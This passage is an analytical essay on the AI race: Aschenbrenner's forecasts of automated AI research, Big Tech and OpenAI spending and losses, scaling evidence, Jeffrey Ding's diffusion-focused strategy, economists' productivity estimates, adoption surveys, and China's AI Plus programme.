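He assumes that existing trends will continue, and measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Using estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, he calculates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 (2023) with 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2 (2019). Training compute for frontier models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little more than threefold. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute, contributed a similar gain each year. He expected both trends to last until the end of 2027 and to increase "effective compute", which combines the two, by another factor of roughly 100,000. He also expected gains from what he calls "unhobbling",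 such as giving a chatbot tools and letting it work on a task for longer.

To illustrate what this would achieve, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He thought another jump of the same size would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. This comparison is the weakest part of this step because, although compute can be counted, no scale runs from preschooler to researcher. He partly admitted this when he called such comparisons "difficult and flawed". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of imminent AGI was built on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

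The next step is automated AI research. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips companies will own by then could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, each soon working at 100 times human speed. His forecast of a decade's algorithmic progress in a year assumes only a tenfold speed-up from a million times more research effort. He thinks models could go from human level to far beyond it in about a year.

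The most important objection Aschenbrenner takes seriously is that researchers need computers to run experiments, and automated researchers would have no more computing power than human ones. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to frontier progress, apparently because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know what the laboratories know. He adds that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments, since they could check every line of code and predict many results. By his account, laboratory staff agreed that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would reduce the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

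A second objection is that the last 10% of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, in which case humans would slow the rest. He thinks this would delay the speed-up by only a couple of years. He answers the objection that ideas get harder to find by saying that research effort would increase far more than was needed to sustain progress in the past. These replies make a large speed-up believable, but they don't establish a factor of ten. That number comes from his judgment of how efficiently automated researchers could use compute, and no such researchers existed when he wrote.

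Aschenbrenner concludes that superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage." This conclusion depends heavily on automated research speeding up progress. If one year of automated research produces ten ordinary years of progress, a country that starts six months late is soon five ordinary years behind. At the present pace, it would be only six months behind and could copy or steal much of the leader's work. Aschenbrenner considered theft a serious danger and wrote that American laboratories were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter." He expected the US government to take over with its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His position therefore differs sharply from effective accelerationism, whose supporters want markets to set the pace.

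He also has a financial interest in the subject. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI and that the essays relied heavily on speculation. His financial interest doesn't make his numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check them, and he published the forecasts in enough detail for anyone to do so.

### Why the same premises lead to opposite advice

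Many people who want to restrain AI accept Aschenbrenner's first two steps, that scaling will keep working and that AI will speed up AI research, and this is why they are afraid. People would have about a year to solve the control problem, which Aschenbrenner also calls unsolved. He concludes that the United States has to get there first and manage a tense period well, while Aguirre, who wants to prohibit AGI, concludes that nobody should enter that period.

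They disagree about how likely a loss of control is, how bad it would be if a rival won, and whether the rival would stop if asked. A simple model shows how these estimates interact. Suppose that a country that races is sure to win, but has a probability c of losing control of its AI, with catastrophic results for everyone. If it holds back, its rival races anyway with probability q and runs the same risk c. If the rival wins and keeps control, the first country considers that a fraction h as bad as the catastrophe. If both hold back, nothing bad happens. Holding back is then the better choice when

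q < c / (c + (1 − c)h)

If h is one half, someone who puts the chance of losing control at 20% should hold back if the chance that the rival races on is below one in three. For someone who puts the chance of losing control at 2%, that threshold drops to about 4%. People with either estimate can believe everything in Aschenbrenner's essay about trends and automated research.

The model treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, which makes racing look better than it is. A country that announces a race gives its rival a reason to race too, and both then have less time for safety work. The model also makes restraint look easier than it is, because it assumes that both countries hold back without anyone having to verify it. Much of the argument between boomers and doomers is about how rivals would respond and whether restraint could be verified, and scaling laws can't settle either question.

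People who don't expect superintelligence can still favour scaling, because better models sell. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, gave a reason for spending that doesn't depend on AGI when she told analysts in October 2026 that the company would keep "investing aggressively to support both our core business and emerging AI initiatives."

### What the companies are spending

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as of late October 2026. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. Leases that hadn't yet begun made up $1.3 trillion of the total, and other orders, such as equipment, construction and energy, made up $1.9 trillion. A similar count in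 July, which excluded Oracle, came to $2.4 trillion.

The total is a rough measure of how much the five companies have committed to AI. It includes items unrelated to data centers, such as consumer devices at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. It leaves out existing leases and debt, as 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) points out, and the companies define their commitments differently. It is also not an annual budget, because it combines orders due within months with leases that run for up to 30 years.

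Capital spending for a single year is easier to interpret. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (December 2026) gives these plans for 2026:

- Amazon: about $220 billion
- Alphabet: up to $205 billion
- Microsoft: about $170 billion
- Meta: up to $145 billion

The four companies' plans add up to about $740 billion, close to the expected figure of $745 billion that *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported in July. According to Tom's Hardware, the same companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the plans imply an increase of about 80% in a year.

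Even very profitable companies can't pay for the build-out from current earnings. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, had turned negative at both Alphabet and Meta by October. Oracle's turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028. Oracle plans to have suppliers provide financing and customers pay in advance, which reduces its own upfront spending and shifts some of the risk to them.

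These budgets don't show how spending will be split between scaling and application, and the companies also rent chips to others. The spending fits Aschenbrenner's prediction of a vast build-out, but it is much weaker evidence that the people who approved it share his reasons.

The labs that train the models are growing fast and, in OpenAI's case, losing a great deal of money. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second and about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and business products. Over the same period, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

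OpenAI thus lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the previous quarter. Its total loss still rose, because revenue grew by about $3.3 billion while costs must have grown by about $4.1 billion. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) notes that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. An operating loss also differs from cash spent. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability."

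Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the same quarter. The two figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. OpenAI told investors in September that its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, was about $70 billion, but a month later it reported about $50 billion. Axios reported in October that the higher number had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. The gap is therefore better evidence of loose reporting than of missing customers, although many took it as an admission of weakness and a sign of a bubble, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put annualized revenue at still about $50 billion at the end of November,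 and this lack of growth is more worrying for OpenAI.

Investors are still willing to pay for the growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and that Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it goes public.

### Does scaling still work?

Many researchers doubted in early 2025 that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The AI Now Institute cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents expressed this doubt. The doubters had some good reasons. Returns to training on more text were diminishing, as the formula predicts, and the supply of text was limited.

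Results since then have gone against the doubters. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems can no longer distinguish between the best models.

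When researchers released MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. They wrote that relying only on larger budgets and parameter counts would be impractical and that new algorithms were probably necessary. Within about a year the best score was 50%, far higher than forecasters had expected, and by the time of Aschenbrenner's essays it was over 90%.

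How far this refutes the survey depends on what "current approaches" means. If it means training larger models on more text, the respondents may have been right, and Aschenbrenner would have agreed that this alone would reach a plateau. FrontierMath scores rose while developers were also scaling reinforcement learning and inference, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. If "current approaches" includes these methods, the forecast looks much worse. Mathematics suits these methods unusually well because answers are easy to check, so near-perfect scores there don't show that models can do every kind of intellectual work. Nobody can formally score the respondents' prediction without an agreed definition of AGI, but anyone who predicted in 2025 that the current methods would soon stall on hard reasoning was wrong.

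The difference between these methods matters less to a company ordering chips than to a scientist, because all of them use more computing power.

### Does it pay?

The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending on AI infrastructure may never pay off. This could happen even if models keep improving, because a technology can work and still lose money for the people who paid for it.

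OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate. The four largest builders planned to spend nearly seven times that annual figure in 2026. This rough comparison overstates the gap between spending and revenue, because the builders also earn money from AI through advertising, cloud services and their own products, and because the assets last for several years. If the buildings and chips bought in 2026 last five years on average, the builders have to earn about $148 billion a year from them just to cover the purchase price, before electricity, staff or any profit. They will also have to recover what they spend in 2027.

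Competition makes it harder to recover the money spent on training. Aschenbrenner noted that in the year after GPT-4's release OpenAI cut its prices for models of that quality by a factor of four to six, and that Google was soon selling a model nearly as good for less than a fiftieth of GPT-4's original price. He rightly presented this as proof of rapid technical progress, but it also means that a model that was very expensive to train can lose most of its commercial value within a year or two. According to The Straits Times, "aggressive price cuts" were part of OpenAI's recovery in 2026. Customers gain from such cuts, but a company that has to keep training better models to keep its customers may never be able to cut its spending and profit from the models it already has.

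Progress could also stall. Laboratories could then spend less on training successors and use their chips to serve existing models, which could make them more profitable for a time, unless cheaper rivals caught up. Companies with 30-year leases would be worse off, because they committed to that capacity on the assumption that demand would keep growing. Local votes against data centers could also limit what these companies build.

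Aschenbrenner's argument mostly doesn't depend on these calculations. If superintelligence arrives before 2030 and determines which countries are powerful, the return on a data center is a minor concern, and a government might pay for the computers even at a loss. Shareholders who don't believe this need paying customers, and the number of businesses that find enough work for the models will depend on how quickly the economy adopts them as well as on how good they are.

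## The proposal to compete on adoption instead of model size

In September 2025, when American companies were already raising their data center budgets, RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argued that the United States was preparing for the wrong kind of competition with China. RAND is a nonprofit that researches public policy, and the paper's author is Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. He objects to the view in national security circles that the competition is a sprint, which the first country to build AGI will win within a few years. He expects an "AI diffusion marathon", a long competition over adoption, and wants a national strategy for it.

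Ding explained the difference between a sprint and a marathon in the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026). The winner of a sprint would get a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner predicts. The marathon lasts for decades and has no obvious finish line. People who believe in the sprint look at research spending, top universities and leading AI companies. Ding would look at whether a breakthrough at OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reaches a small business in Iowa, where he grew up, or in the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

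*The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, by Schneider and Mittelsteadt, had already called for a "diffusion-centric AI policy" during the Biden administration, mainly because they thought America's lead in models and chips wouldn't last. Engineers change employers, spies steal models and anyone can download open-weight ones. Ding, by contrast, told a Senate committee in 2023 that the lead should endure, and repeated a judgment he had published with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind. That judgment has held up poorly, since a Chinese model topped a coding ranking in July 2026. But this helps his larger argument, because if rivals can match a new model within months, countries will differ more in how they use models than in which models they have.

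### Why broad engineering skill can beat first invention

Ding's argument begins with three characteristics of a general-purpose technology, which he gave in an interview with The Wire China. It can keep improving, it has many uses, and its full effect depends on complementary technologies in the industries that use it. The third characteristic explains why the benefits come late. A factory that bought an electric motor gained little until somebody redesigned the factory around it. By Ding's account, electrification took about four decades after the first dynamo to raise American productivity, because it needed other inventions, such as the steam turbine.

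Each industry therefore has to adapt the technology to its own needs, which takes large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. A country that has them grows faster for decades, and in Ding's view long-run growth sustains military and political influence. The country that invents a technology can't keep it to itself. Ding's *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) cites an estimate, based on 135 years of data, that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

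His main historical evidence is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Much of the growth came from machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. Britain, France and Germany were stronger scientific powers and built sophisticated machine tools of their own. Yet *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) reports that by 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones.

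Ding told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but it taught them fundamental theory and didn't connect them to industry. American land-grant colleges and technical institutes produced engineers for ordinary manufacturing, and common standards for screw threads and other components made it easier for one firm to use another's methods. Germany also led in chemical invention, but American universities turned chemical engineering into a profession with a common language, and its members could work in glass, ceramics, food processing or oil refining.

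The German case rules out the simplest version of the theory, that the country with the most engineers wins. But the horsepower figure shows only that Americans used more machines. Economic historians have offered other explanations, including scarce and expensive labour, plentiful natural resources and a very large home market, all of which would have led manufacturers to buy machines even if American colleges had been worse. Ding also has only a few industrial revolutions to compare. His history makes it plausible that skills limit how fast a technology spreads, but doesn't show how much they mattered compared with wages.

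Ding has tried to measure the same thing in the present by dividing the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into those that reflect invention and those that reflect diffusion. The two countries were nearly level on invention, where China's average rank was 13.8 and the United States' was 11.9. China was much further behind on diffusion, with an average rank of 47.2 against 26.9 for the United States. These figures predate ChatGPT and China's AI Plus programme, so they are weak evidence of which country now adopts AI faster.

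Ding also told the senators that his argument is about economic competition and applies less to military power, control of supply chains or prestige, where putting invention first may be right. This is a large exception, because Aschenbrenner's case for the sprint is mostly about military power. Ding adds, though, that a military can be first to field a weapon and still fail to spread it through its branches.

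### What a diffusion strategy would contain

The RAND paper is mostly about how the United States should carry out such a strategy, and Ding's earlier proposals are quite concrete. In his testimony and his 2024 essay he recommended:

- more support for community colleges, so that they can train people to work with AI
- applied technology centers, which test equipment and do practical research for businesses
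- field services such as the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federally supported network of specialists who help smaller manufacturers adopt new technology
- a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice from 1972 to 1995

He doesn't oppose spending on elite research, but complains that it is the standard recommendation for every strategic technology. He also thinks export controls and visa restrictions can't feasibly cut China off from AI, because no country has managed to monopolize a foundational invention. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* adds a proposal that unemployed and underemployed young Americans, who are often good with off-the-shelf tools, help businesses adopt AI.

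Measures like these cost very little compared with the data center build-out. The four largest builders' combined spending plans for 2026 are more than 4,000 times the roughly $175 million that Congress gave the Manufacturing Extension Partnership in 2024. A government could increase the program's budget tenfold without noticeably reducing the chips or engineers available for frontier training. At this level of spending, the two strategies compete more for officials' attention than for money. The Trump administration named slow adoption as a bottleneck in its July 2025 AI plan, but Ding thinks its other policies have done far more harm than good to diffusion.

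Supporters of diffusion disagree about regulation. Schneider and Mittelsteadt want light regulation. They oppose licences for AI because licences would raise prices and keep out competitors, but they want transparency rules and public spending on safety to prevent a backlash. Ding told the Senate that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water" and shouldn't prevent sensible guardrails.

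Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, goes further and treats safety as part of winning. He expects AI accidents to become routine because companies are putting unpredictable agents (models that act on their own) into already complex and tightly connected systems. On this view, a country should maximize AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents. If one country gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to incidents, while a slower one gains 80 and loses 10, the slower country is ahead by 70 to 60. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

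Adoption is also only one of several goals a government might choose. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, argue that a plan for AI technology isn't yet a national strategy, and offer six archetypal ones. A summary written by ChatGPT and published by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As lists them as technological leadership, domestic diffusion, predominance in global AI networks, domestic safety and alignment, shared benefits for Americans, and shared benefits for the world. By that list, Sacks and Krishnan's aim of having the world run on American chips and models is a strategy of global predominance, not domestic diffusion. American companies can win customers abroad without spreading the use of AI at home. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, also treats integration into the economy and influence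 over the global AI ecosystem as separate races.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Ding's theory doesn't explain why AI should spread as slowly as electricity did. The best-known argument that it will is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that people will control AI and set the pace at which they absorb it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

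They separate four stages that forecasts tend to combine. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms start using the products, and organisations then change how they work to get the full benefit. Better models directly speed up the first stage. The others depend on training, habits, contracts, laws and, in fields such as medicine, evidence that mistakes won't be fatal. Handling 95 out of 100 insurance claims correctly is an impressive test result, but an insurer using the model would still have to find the five it got wrong.

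In *AGI is not a milestone*, a companion essay on AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan conclude that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would change nothing for businesses or policymakers. The economic effects would still depend on complementary innovations, which spread "at human (and societal) timescales." They also expect societies to deal with AI's risks much as with those of other technologies, by making institutions more resilient, and don't favour drastic restrictions on who may build advanced AI.

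The comparison with electricity may understate how quickly AI can spread. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts electrification at about 40 years and computerization at about 20, and raises the possibility that AI will speed up its own adoption by automating compliance work and helping with regulatory approvals. Offices also already have computers and internet connections, so an agent that can operate the same software as a human employee requires less reorganization than an electric motor did. Legal liability and licensing remain obstacles, though, and matter most in health care and education, which are a large part of the economy.

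### Acemoglu's estimate and Korinek's reply

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize that year, gave a famously low estimate of the value of wider AI use. He used the standard economic result that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by approximately those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

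He calculated the share from existing studies. About 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, were exposed to AI. Companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. The share affected is 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6%.

For the saving, he used studies of early AI tools for writing and customer service, in which labour costs fell by about 27% on average. Labour makes up only about 57% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15.4%. The product of the two is

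0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

which is a productivity gain of 0.71% over a whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. Another version of the paper uses a slightly smaller saving and arrives at 0.66%. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high. The studies covered tasks that are easy to learn because success is easy to recognise, whereas much of the economy consists of tasks like diagnosing a persistent cough or teaching a class of teenagers, where it isn't.

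The formula makes it easy to see which assumptions matter. The first row of this table is his, and the others change the inputs.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| 19.9% (every task he counted as exposed) | 15.4% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The 23% figure is the most questionable input. It comes from research on computer vision (software that interprets images), not language models. Raising it to 100% more than quadruples the result.

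Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, objects to treating the affected share as fixed. As AI Frontiers explains his view, tasks lie along a continuum of difficulty rather than dividing into easy ones that AI can do and hard ones that it can't, and models move up the continuum as developers add compute and data. A ten-year forecast based on what models could do in the first year would therefore be too low, and the error would grow each year. In one of his scenarios, economic growth reaches 18% a year. AI Frontiers calls this a 25-fold difference from Acemoglu's forecast, but that compares a yearly rate with a ten-year total. The difference between the yearly rates is more than 200-fold.

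Even the last row of the table falls far short of Korinek's highest scenario, since 25% over ten years is only about 2.3% a year. To reach 18%, machines have to replace nearly all human labour, so that the economy can grow as fast as people can build more machines. Someone can therefore accept Korinek's criticism of the 4.6% and still expect fairly ordinary growth. Many forecasts fall in between. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about 1.5% to annual productivity growth for a decade, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects barely 0.5%. They agree that AI can do useful work and differ mainly over how much regulation, liability and inertia will get in the way.

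### How widely Americans use AI

By December 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math". The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Every two weeks the bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI recently, so occasional and heavy users count the same. In late 2025 it widened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. Older figures may therefore not be comparable, including the rates below 10% that AI Frontiers reported for most sectors.

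The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead of businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily, according to "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026). The 53% figure is higher than the Census figure partly because many employees work for large firms, which each count only once in a survey of businesses, and partly because some people use AI even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

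Neither survey shows whether this use is profitable. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies whether AI has had any effect on their operating profit. In "The state of AI in 2026", published in August, 37% said it had, a share no higher than a year earlier, even though models had improved greatly in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this result if organisations, rather than models, were holding adoption back.

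But the flat line doesn't prove that AI left productivity unchanged. Respondents report their own impressions, and a manager may not know what caused a small change in profit. Competition also keeps gains from showing up in profits. If every accounting firm uses AI to cut its costs by 10% and lowers its prices to keep its clients, the economy becomes more productive, but their profits don't change. And a yes-or-no question doesn't show when a company's gain grows from small to large.

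### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The survey results on profits did not change, but results on a direct test of paid work changed very quickly. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced that test, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. They collected 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A typical project had taken the freelancer more than ten hours, and some had taken over a hundred.

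An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what the freelancer delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that pass. A half-finished animation or a corrupted file gets no credit, which makes the index much stricter than a multiple-choice test.

The best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects, in October 2025. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

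These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can do only a fixed list of tasks, which supports Korinek. Many of the projects are work that Acemoglu would call hard, because no simple rule defines a good architectural drawing. But the selection favours AI in other ways, because someone has already written the brief and gathered the files, the agent doesn't need to negotiate with a client or coordinate with colleagues, and nobody has to be physically present. An agent that fails 59% of the time also needs someone who can judge its work before it goes to a client. So the index can rise sharply while McKinsey's figure stays flat at 37%, at least for a while.

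### Should a company wait for a better model?

Such rapid improvement is a problem for anyone who wants to spend on adoption now. A design studio would probably have done better to wait than to spend 2025 building elaborate software to work around the weaknesses of an agent that could do 2.5% of projects.

Suppose that adapting today's model costs K and then saves b a month, and that after T months a much better model arrives. A share s of the earlier work, such as tidied records or trained staff, remains useful and reduces the cost of adopting the new model. If both companies then use the new model equally well, adapting early is better than waiting only if

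bT > (1 − s)K

With K at $120,000, b at $8,000 and T at 12 months, the early company saves $96,000 before the new model arrives. If none of its work carries over, it ends up $24,000 worse off than a company that waited. If half carries over, it is $36,000 better off.

So the objection is strong against software whose only purpose is to compensate for a model's current faults, and companies should be reluctant to pay for it. The objection is weak against investment in clean data, staff who know how to check a model's output, and clear rules about liability, because these keep their value when the model changes. Most of Ding's recommendations are of this second kind, since a community college doesn't train students for one particular model. Waiting also has a drawback that the formula leaves out, because a company that has never used AI may take longer to benefit from the better model.

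Somebody also has to train the better model. An individual company or a smaller country can leave this to others and adopt the models they release. The United States can't do so as easily, because its own companies train many of those models.

### If AI automates its own research

Ding's view of AI competition as a marathon depends on the frontier moving slowly enough for others to catch up. That would no longer hold if AI sped up its own research as much as Aschenbrenner expects. Fist, Khan and colleagues judge in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research "has empirical support."

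*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, models a leader and a follower that both have AGI but differ in how good their technology is, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they own. Sytsma runs the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, imitation and the difficulty of expanding quickly erode the early lead until the two converge. In others, the lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer compete.

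Automated research is enough to produce the second outcome, and the follower will find it very hard to stop once it has started. A lead can also become permanent without self-improving AI, either because a country that deploys AI widely improves the technology by learning from its use, or because it spends the extra income on more hardware. The follower has a better chance of interrupting these two processes, especially early on.

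This complicates both positions. Even if Ding is wrong to treat AI as just another general-purpose technology, he could still be right that a government should care about diffusion, because wide use can itself create a decisive lead. The sprinters could lose such a lead by neglecting deployment, even if they are right that it is possible. However, Sytsma's results depend on the strong assumptions that AGI substitutes perfectly for human labour and works reliably, with no misuse or loss of control. These assumptions exclude both the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise and the danger that doomers worry about.

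A lead in diffusion would matter least for uses that need only a few machines. A government could use a far superior model for cyberattacks or weapons design without waiting for its small businesses to adopt AI. Ding's exception for military power covers this case, but it also means that an official whose main fear is a military surprise can't take reassurance from his theory.

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, describes how the best strategy depends on the forecast. If AGI is close, the United States should go all out to get it, and if AI resembles the dot-com bubble, it should avoid overbuilding. The education policies central to Ding's program also depend on the forecast. Ding values engineers because someone has to adapt a general technology to each business. A model that could study a company's records, write the software it needs and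 train the staff would do much of that work itself, making a large supply of human engineers less valuable than it was to American factories in 1907.

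## China's AI Plus programme

In August 2025, a few weeks before RAND published Ding's case for competing on adoption, China's government announced AI Plus (also written "AI+"), a ten-year plan to spread AI through almost every part of the economy and public life. The government has largely chosen applications over AGI, but China's leading AI companies openly want AGI and train models that are only months behind the best American ones. Many observers miss this difference when they treat AI Plus as proof that China chose applications while America chose AGI.

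### What the plan asks for

The "plus" stands for adding AI to a sector, as in "AI plus manufacturing." The name copies Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to bring businesses and public services online. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, named six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods (mainly work, education and health), public governance and global cooperation. It listed dozens of uses within these fields, including crop breeding, government paperwork and philosophy research.

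The programme also aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035, but sets no numerical target for that goal.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the State Council didn't define penetration. Its examples of smart devices include connected cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. If the rate means the share of phones that come with an AI assistant, the government could reach 70% as people replaced their old phones, even if most owners ignored the assistant. If it means the share of companies that let agents do real work, 70% by 2027 would be extraordinary.

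Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (September 2025) that he asked several people whether the targets cover only the six fields or the whole economy. He got several different answers, some of them from Chinese specialists in law and policy. He thinks the targets are nearly impossible to meet and that nobody could measure them anyway, but that they matter as a signal to officials.

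The State Council's AI Plus document doesn't mention AGI, as Gong Ke, a professor at Nankai University, pointed out at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In the document, the State Council asks for breakthroughs in AI chips and in the technology for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and for research into new model architectures. Gong was therefore wrong to say that it didn't mention chips either, as Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports he did. The State Council is still pursuing better models and more computing power, but it treats them as supports for adoption.

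### "General AI" in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert responses, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one.

One of those 52 mentions attracted most of the attention abroad. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to support several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI." Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the same term as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

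The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI, general AI or general-purpose AI depending on the context, as GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* explains. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that officials usually mean AI that can do many tasks rather than just one. He cites a 2023 article in the Party newspaper, the People's Daily, that draws this contrast. But the same article equates the term with "strong AI" that generalizes as people do, which is close to what many Americans mean by AGI.

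Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), described the plan as the first important national policy document to mention AGI. Chan had already found one mention in the government's 2017 AI plan, but it was in a phrase about mathematical theory, and the new wording is a small step up from that. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, notes that the government's 2026 work report, which lists tasks for the year, doesn't mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing regards it as a worthwhile long-term research goal but doesn't want to stake the country's future on it. Her reading fits the plan, in which the government promised only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters when American companies were already building them.

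### How officials turn the plan into use

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, wrote AI Plus and coordinates it. Ministries and regional governments must work out what to do in their own areas. Sheehan describes this as "call-and-response." The leadership announces a priority, and local officials who visibly act on it can expect better performance reviews and faster promotion. Private investors then follow the subsidies.

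The local response to a central plan can be large and not very selective. After the 2017 AI plan, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved in. A police branch in Beijing bought software for tracking people on security cameras. Sheehan thinks many such projects are wasteful individually, but that a campaign can still be worthwhile if the technology is useful in enough places.

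In manufacturing, the State Council asked for AI at every stage from design and pilot testing to production and service, and for national bases where companies can try out applications. The follow-up plan for this sector, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes the selection of 1,000 benchmark enterprises, a result officials can count. A city that wants its factories on the list has a reason to help pay for their pilot projects, and other manufacturers can copy the ones that work.

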